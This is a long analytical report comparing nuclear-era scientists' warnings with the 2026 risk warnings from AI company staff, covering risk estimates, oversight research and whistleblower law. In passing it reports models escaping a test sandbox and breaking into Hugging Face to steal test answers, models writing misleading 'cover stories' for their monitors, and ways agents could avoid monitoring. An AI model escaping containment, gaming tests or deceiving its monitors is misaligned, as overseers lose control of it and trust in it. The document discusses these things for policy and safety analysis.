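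Some of the people who were not worried told Eberhart that there was no use worrying about something they could not help. This suggests that the movement was weakened more by the lack of anything an ordinary person could do about the danger than by the fear itself. The campaign against the May-Johnson bill had given people a specific bill to oppose and a congressman to write to, and it worked, but they had no similar way to influence Stalin.

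### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

The scientists' ideas got furthest in early 1946, when a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, asked a board of consultants for a plan. Lilienthal chaired the board, and Oppenheimer was its leading physicist. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would control uranium and thorium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself.

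The plan addressed a problem that Franck's committee had left unresolved. If countries could run their own plants, inspectors would have to prove that material was secretly going into bombs. Under the plan, only the authority could run them, so any national plant would be a violation in itself and much easier to identify.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the talks continued for a few years before ending in deadlock.

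*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of studies that compare nuclear weapons with AI, summarises two explanations. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet government saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The Nuclear Museum adds that discoveries of Soviet espionage helped break down the negotiations.

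These explanations are compatible, and Baruch's changes probably did not decide the outcome. The original report would also have let the United States keep its bombs during a transition, while the Soviet Union opened its territory and gave up its own programme. Even if Stalin had accepted, the plan would have faced an American public that had overwhelmingly rejected giving the United Nations control of the bomb.

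## What AI company staff have said about risk, and how it was received

Researchers now study the Baruch Plan and other nuclear episodes for possible lessons about AI. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about governing AI. Most of them concern states, treaties and regulators, and only a handful cover in detail the years when scientists were trying to warn their governments.

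Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons object that a bomb is a physical weapon, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy. Hatz accepts this but thinks much of the comparison's usefulness does not depend on the two technologies being alike. It is also useful to know when a nuclear policy would clearly fail for AI.

Ord reports that in 1941 Bush told scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. He calls this a large mistake, since the politicians spent so little time on the subject themselves. He thinks the government should have commissioned written advice from the scientists, with no obligation to follow it. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe concluded from the years 1944 to 1951 that technical experts can do a lot to shape policy, though opponents may call them politically naive. They also warned that this history is in effect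 a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome.

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, differ from the Manhattan Project in ways that affect how a warning gets out. They are private businesses that protect their secrets with trade-secret law and employment contracts, some of which have also barred former employees from criticising the company. Rotblat agreed to tell nobody why he was leaving Los Alamos, but an AI researcher can resign and post the reasons online the same day. Company executives also issue some of the warnings.

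Experts also disagree more about the danger of AI than they did about that of nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that people could easily see how nuclear weapons might be dangerous, especially after Hiroshima, whereas the accident risks of AI are subtler and understanding them depends more on theory. In 2021 they also listed openness as a difference, because AI research was widely known and nuclear research was secret. That difference has since narrowed, as the leading companies now keep their strongest models private.

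### Early departures and the "Right to Warn" letter

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's risks. A year later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who worked on safety there, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them withheld their names. They argued that the companies had little obligation to share what they knew about the risks, so the public depended on employees to speak up. They asked the companies to allow criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous channel for concerns, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. The letter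 was mainly about the conditions for giving a warning, and it did not estimate how likely a disaster was.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter was too general for an official to act on, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* described it as expressing a deep concern for "something".

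### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of competing companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so they asked the U.S. government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

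An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of the company's other founders. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, a vice president for AI safety at Google. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

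The signers did not ask any company to slow down, and they named no level of danger at which the world should. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause" but would like to have the option. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who signed, later wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the letter. Both may be right about different signers. Someone who wanted to stop at once could support developing tools for pacing, and so could someone who hoped never to use them. That probably helped the statement attract so many names.

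The executives' signatures gave the statement weight but made the number of signatures harder to interpret. Szilard's 1945 petition went against the wishes of the people running the project, whereas an Anthropic employee who signed in 2026 was agreeing with the chief executive. That made signing safer, and it may have put some pressure on people to join in. The signers were also a minority of the many thousands of people these companies employ, and the statement doesn't show what the rest think.

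The signers had a recent, concrete example. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Unlike most of what AI staff worry about, this had already happened, and a company outside OpenAI could confirm it.

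Some signers added personal comments, and several admitted that progress had been faster than they had forecast. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do, called the recent pace "a shock". At a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, Ord had noticed that people who built AI thought it conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, while safety experts thought it conservative to assume that it would be faster. Fermi and Szilard had disagreed about fission in the same way. Judging by the 2026 comments, the safety experts' assumption was the better one.

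Four days before the statement, a group of companies led by Microsoft had published a letter opposing restrictions on "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. They argued that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Willison counted 235 companies among the signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI, whose chief scientist had signed the statement. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, but open-weight models would make pacing harder, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

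### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

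Coxon thought the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not claim the safety work was fake. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but believed they had to build such systems before someone less careful did.

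In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared it would have to "cut corners" later. His warning was mostly a forecast of how companies behave in a race, not a report of misconduct. He had been at Anthropic only four months and may not have seen everything. He also thought "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people there justify pressing on, much as fear of a German bomb had kept people at work in 1943.

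Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. Outsiders usually cannot check such a claim, but two of his colleagues publicly supported him within a day.

Evan Hubinger led alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

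Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that developers carried on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed they were racing against less responsible rivals. He said developers' methods could "nudge" an AI towards better behaviour but not align it robustly. Their plan, insofar as they had one, was to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment training to align the next one better than people can align today's. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

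These replies are better evidence than most resignation letters because Hubinger and Marks gave their names, kept their jobs, and were describing the field they work in. But both were safety researchers, and people often choose that work because they are already worried. When Marks wrote that "AI developers believe" their technology could cause extinction, he may have been describing the people around him better than the industry, as Coxon's remark about OpenAI's staff suggests. A confidential poll could settle the question, as one partly did at the Met Lab, but Marks did not cite one.

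### What a 10 per cent estimate rests on

Hubinger offered no calculation for his figure. There are no past cases to count, and nothing corresponds to the comparison of energy gained and energy lost that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could make for the air. Anyone who gives such a number has to combine several judgments. One simple way to do it is

chance of extinction = A × B × C

Here A is the chance that someone builds superintelligence within the decade, B is the chance that it escapes control if they do, and C is the chance that it then kills everyone. If A is 50 per cent, B is 40 and C is 50, multiplying them gives 10 per cent. With 70, 60 and 70 the result is 29 per cent, and with 30, 20 and 30 it is just under 2. These values are illustrative, but none is absurd. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach answers that differ by a factor of about sixteen.

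Hubinger's expertise helps him more with some of these steps than with others. He knows the state of alignment research as well as anyone, so his statement that Anthropic has no plan is strong evidence about B, and probably more informative than the percentage. A depends on forecasts of progress, which people inside the companies are well placed to make, though they have often been wrong. C depends on what a superintelligence could do and how governments would respond, and nobody is an expert on that.

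People inside and outside AI companies also interpret a 10 per cent risk differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, while almost nobody else would accept such odds from an aeroplane or a drug. Rabi made the same objection in 1939, when Fermi called a 10 per cent chance "remote". The table compares Hubinger's figure with others that Axios and Nolan report.

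| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Typical AI researcher, 2022 | 5% | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI | Not stated |
| Typical AI researcher, 2022 | 10% | The same, from losing control of AI | Not stated |

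These figures are less similar than they look. Amodei's includes outcomes that people might survive. Hubinger's covers only what happens before a set date, which makes it a much stronger claim than the same percentage with no time limit.

The last two rows, from an AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, show how unstable such estimates can be. Losing control of AI is only one way it might cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. AI Impacts asked different people each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have affected the answers about as much as anything the researchers knew. A larger AI Impacts survey in 2023 produced the same two medians. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, so they cannot show what researchers think now.

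### The "Compton constant"

One proposal is to replace personal estimates of the risk with a calculation. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) use "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of superintelligent AI. The name comes from the story about Compton and the atmosphere, which they call apocryphal. They misstate the story's figure as three in 100,000, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's interview.

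Engels and colleagues studied a plan much like the one Marks described. People would use a trusted AI to supervise a slightly stronger one, and once they trusted that one, they would use it to supervise a third. To estimate how often supervision might work, the researchers had AI models play four games in which one side tries to deceive the other or escape from it. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it.

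They rated the players on the Elo scale, used in chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. When the supervised AI was 400 points ahead of its supervisor in general ability, supervision had an estimated 9 to 14 per cent chance of succeeding in three of the games. In the fourth, a debate before a judge, the chance was about 52 per cent, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

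Engels and colleagues also considered what happens if people take the same risk repeatedly. If the chance of losing control is p each time, the chance of still having control after n rounds is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 10 per cent, this falls below one half after seven rounds. A risk that a company might accept once could therefore be unacceptable if taken repeatedly.

This approach lets anyone rerun the games and dispute the assumptions, but Engels and colleagues do not present their results as estimates of the real danger. The games were simple, and a model that follows instructions to act out an escape may behave differently from one that is trying to escape. If a company calculated its Compton constant this way today, the answer would depend mostly on which game it chose. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found the atmosphere safe even on pessimistic assumptions, but nobody has reached a similarly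 reassuring result for AI.

### What the sceptics dispute

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the companies, said he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes him among the September responses. He objects to the last step of the estimate, C. People who give high figures can answer that a chess player may expect to lose to a stronger opponent without knowing which moves will beat them. That answer is reasonable, but it makes their claim very hard to test.

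Brookings, an American research institute, disputed the first step, arguing that the companies were not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity. It accepted that policymakers would eventually have to deal with this risk, but wanted them to spend most of their time on more urgent ones. Its argument about timing is now much harder to defend. In the same week as Coxon's resignation, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. But breaking into Hugging Face is still far from threatening everyone's life.

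Another objection is that insiders have been wrong before. The writer Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. This is a single anecdote, and Rahtz's comment shows insiders making the opposite mistake, but it is a good reason not to treat access to a laboratory as proof of good judgement.

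### Unnamed sources in November

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported on internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*, based on what more than two dozen sources had told Axios. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

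This is a different kind of evidence from a signed post. Unnamed sources can describe internal disputes that a named employee would be fired for discussing, and two dozen of them are much harder to dismiss than one. But readers cannot tell how many were current employees, how many worked on safety, or whether they had seen the behaviour themselves. Someone "familiar with the internal debates" may not have taken part in them, and "many employees" doesn't mean much without a total.

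Several employees also contradicted Marks's claim that concern rose with seniority, saying that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers, or the employees may have judged executives by their decisions rather than their private fears.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that the debates were taking place. Anthropic's reply supported part of the employees' case, because a model that can deceive its monitors is also dangerous to the company using it.

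### Washington and the public

Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, and politicians responded almost at once. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who was already proposing a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, used the resignation to argue for the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to oversee advanced models. The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, called that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, Fortune (2026) reported.

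The Trump administration was much less receptive in September. Four days before Coxon resigned, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that the contest was between China and the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause," because the Chinese would not. That is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone, but it does not answer *Pacing the Frontier*, which had made the same point about competition and asked for an international effort because of it.

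Administration officials had also forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another, according to Nolan's July article. Axios reported that Altman said in July he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development, but by September Bessent was publicly ruling out a pause.

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, dismissed the September warnings as a "doom loop". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could limit the harm. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, so he was not a neutral judge of its staff. David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, instead demanded that Anthropic delay its planned public share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Anthropic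 went ahead with the sale that autumn.

The argument had changed little since Leike's resignation, which drew about 6 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks Coxon found a readier audience because Americans had turned against data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. In one recent poll, 64 per cent said it was not a good thing to build them rapidly, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. These answers show hostility to the industry, but not a public belief that AI might kill everyone. People who oppose a data centre because of their bills may lose interest in the larger risk if the bills come down.

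Lichtenberg also suggests a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can happen as easily to a true claim as to a false one, so the 100 million views are no evidence either way about whether Coxon was right.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

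Many people suspected that the warnings were a marketing campaign. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics said Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that only large companies could afford. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' editors took the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

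Coxon does not fit this theory well. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused it of acting irresponsibly too. Hubinger's reply also seems unlikely to help sell shares, since he told investors that the company had no plan for its central safety problem. Sacks used the controversy as a reason to stop the sale.

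The charge is stronger against the companies than against their staff. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote that technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports his example, OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Anthropic's record was different, because Amodei had called for the government to vet advanced models before release. His call could be sincere and still help Anthropic, because a large company can bear the cost of vetting more easily than a new competitor.

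A company's actions after a warning are better evidence than the warning. In an essay on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, but on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

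## Laws and company rules for AI staff who raise concerns

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report that their employer has broken the law, but little of what AI staff warned about in 2026 was illegal. No American statute forbids a company from training a model it does not know how to control, so an employee fired for telling the government about such a model may have no legal claim. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers dangers as well as crimes, but only for government employees.

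Contracts can make the problem worse. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, in which they promised not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the terms would have applied indefinitely and covered even criticism based on public facts.

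Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, reports that he risked about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Citing a post on the forum LessWrong, AIWI adds that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release. The others may have been released without confirming it publicly. Kokotajlo signed the "Right to Warn" letter that June.

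OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another company could offer its staff the same terms. Bullock and Arnold think a court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could still keep people quiet.

### Who may report what, and to whom

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law with whistleblower protections written for AI staff. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how an amendment to New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, removed a section that would have protected employees and contractors. AI staff in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, which is better than might be expected of an old law that does not mention AI.

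A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. Since 2 August 2026, it has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The last row of the table describes a bill that has not become law.

| Rules | Who is covered | What danger counts | Where to report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; not contractors | A "specific and substantial" danger from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | State attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people in the company | Lawsuit, court orders and legal fees; state fines of up to $10,000 |
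| New York: section 740 | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | A "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" | A supervisor or a public body | Lawsuit for reinstatement, lost pay and costs |
| EU: directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former staff and others | Only a danger that involves a suspected breach of EU law | The company or the authorities; the public in some cases | Reinstatement and back pay |
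| Federal: AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or certain people in the company | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. It is also unclear which employees the act covers. A court could decide that it covers anyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophes. All employees can still report violations of the law, including violations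 of SB 53.

The $10,000 fine is only 0.002 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as "large" under the act. A lawsuit would worry a company more, partly because of the burden of proof. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, an employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

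### A dangerous model and no broken rule

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose routine safety test finds that a new model can, with some coaxing, plan and execute cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company also misrepresents the results in public, which SB 53 has since made illegal for large developers if the statements concern catastrophic risks. Suppose instead that the company makes no false statements, follows its own published safety rules and uses the model only internally. One of its engineers thinks the safeguards are easy to get around and wants to tell the government.

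In California, the engineer would first have to be one of the employees SB 53 covers. Losses of tens of millions of dollars are far below the law's billion-dollar threshold, so the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that a single attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, as an attack on hospitals or a power grid might. Under the definitions published by FindLaw, a risk is also catastrophic only if it involves a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI reads this as excluding the risk that criminals will direct a model's attacks, however many people it threatens.

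SB 53's threshold would also exclude some dangers that turned out to be real. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical employee who foresaw the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models evaded the company's control, but nobody died and there is no sign of a billion dollars in damage, so the employee would not have met the law's test even by predicting exactly what happened.

One provision of SB 53 applies even if there have been no deaths or damage. A developer must report to the state within 15 days if its model deceives it to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Any employee can report a failure to do this. In November, unnamed staff told Axios that models had written "cover stories" for their monitors. They may have been describing such incidents, but their accounts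 were too general to tell.

The engineer would be better protected in New York. Section 740, quoted in *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025), protects someone who "reasonably believes" that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law sets no minimum number of deaths. The engineer would normally have to try to raise the problem with the company before going to a public body. But few of the leading companies' staff work in New York.

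A colleague working under EU law could report only a suspected breach. There was no breach in this case, but whistleblowers need only reasonable cause to believe that one occurred, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so someone who honestly thought the safeguards too weak to meet that duty might be protected even if investigators disagreed. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from using a model internally, as here.

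The colleague could at least report anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets people with a professional connection to an AI model's provider send documents in any EU language and answer questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission's AI Office should say within fourteen working days whether it can handle a report, and should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The tool opened in late 2025, months before protection against retaliation was guaranteed for these reports.

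The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would probably protect the engineer, but it covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not the danger itself. An engineer who went to Congress the morning after the test, before managers had decided what to do, would therefore have a weaker claim than one who waited until they had made a bad decision.

"Specific" could be a harder condition to meet than "substantial". Bullock and Arnold think reports of highly speculative future harms would probably not qualify. Hubinger warned of human extinction, which is about as substantial as a danger can be, but his warning did not identify a particular model or failure. A report of a test result would be more likely to qualify for protection.

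None of the three American texts explicitly protects people who go to the press or post online. The EU directive does so only under certain conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the authorities to act within three months. The warnings that received most attention in 2026 were public posts, so these laws would have done little for the people who wrote them. The laws also would not stop a company from asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it publicly. SB 53 and the federal bill override a contract only where it blocks a protected report.

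### The proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Bullock and Arnold thought it as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action by June 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that urged the health committee's chairman to back the bill.

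In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same text to the annual defence authorisation bill. Sayidali and colleagues say this version extended protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covered them. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so it was not yet clear whether the amendment would become law.

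The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, also contains whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). It would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If the override included SB 53's protections, California staff would depend on whatever replaced them. In July, members introduced part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act, which concerns audits and transparency reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

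None of the three whistleblower proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

### Channels inside the companies

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee who made the report each month and share reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any who are accused. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation case. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no retaliation claim under this part of the law. The company may be able to guess who made a report if few people have access to the information in it.

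It is hard to judge how well these channels work, because the companies publish so little about them. In *AI Companies*, AIWI rates six of them on three levels of openness:

- All six disclose that they have a whistleblowing policy.
- Only OpenAI has published the policy itself.
- None publishes results, such as how many reports it received or what happened to the people who made them.

The ratings measure openness, not the quality of the policies. Anthropic's rating may be out of date, because Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in late 2025 that the company was about to publish its policy. The article criticizes OpenAI's policy for giving few specific guarantees and for sending reports to the legal team that would also have to defend the company. It also reports that one company, which AIWI would not name, responded to AIWI's campaign for openness with a cease-and-desist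 letter.

AIWI interviewed current and former staff and found that many did not know about or understand their employer's system for raising concerns. One person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing group.

A larger staff survey, which AIWI designed with Coventry University, could provide better evidence. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they have. AIWI has promised a report, but no results are available yet. Respondents choose whether to take part, so the survey cannot measure what share of all staff are worried. AIWI also has to exclude impostors without identifying anyone.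 A nervous employee might notice that AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

AIWI has also collected 22 cases of people who raised concerns at AI and other technology companies. The six named whistleblowers all tried internal channels first, and in all six cases the company later changed something. That success rate is probably misleading, because a complaint that achieves nothing is less likely to become a well-known case. In the other sixteen cases, people spoke anonymously to journalists. One of these cases concerns OpenAI's reported use of a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to find out who had seen leaked information. AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate any of the cases.

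### Disputed dismissals

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues report that in the few weeks before, she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove either account.

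SB 53's rule on the burden of proof is meant for disputes like this one, but it might not have helped her. Her reported concerns were about harm to children, and the law would not have protected her for raising them unless she had also alleged a broken law or a catastrophic risk.

In an earlier dispute at Google, Timnit Gebru, who helped lead the company's work on AI ethics, left in December 2020 after executives blocked a paper on the risks of large language models. According to AIWI, her manager had approved the paper, and Google pushed her out for raising concerns. Google said that the paper did not meet its standards, that she had threatened to leave unless the company met certain conditions, and that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned.

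Employers rarely say that they dismissed someone for raising a concern. Similarly, the Atomic Energy Commission dropped Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb from its final case against him in 1954. An outsider usually needs internal messages to decide between the employer's account and the employee's, and a court can order a company to produce them only if the employee has a legal claim.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

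In the autumn of 2026, two companies began letting outsiders look for problems from inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

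OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

An earlier test shows what such access can achieve. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining the system that OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published on 22 October, describes several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. It also reports that when the researchers began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, the training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Finding such gaps was the researchers' job, but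 an employee who reported this one would have had to complain about colleagues' work.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to bank examiners, who work inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection against retaliation, so a company could respond to an unwelcome report by not renewing the arrangement. Companies can also use redaction rights to remove more than they should, as the Army's censors did with the Franck Report. An evaluator who can at least say publicly that a company removed something important is in a much stronger position than Franck was.

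### What disclosure can cost

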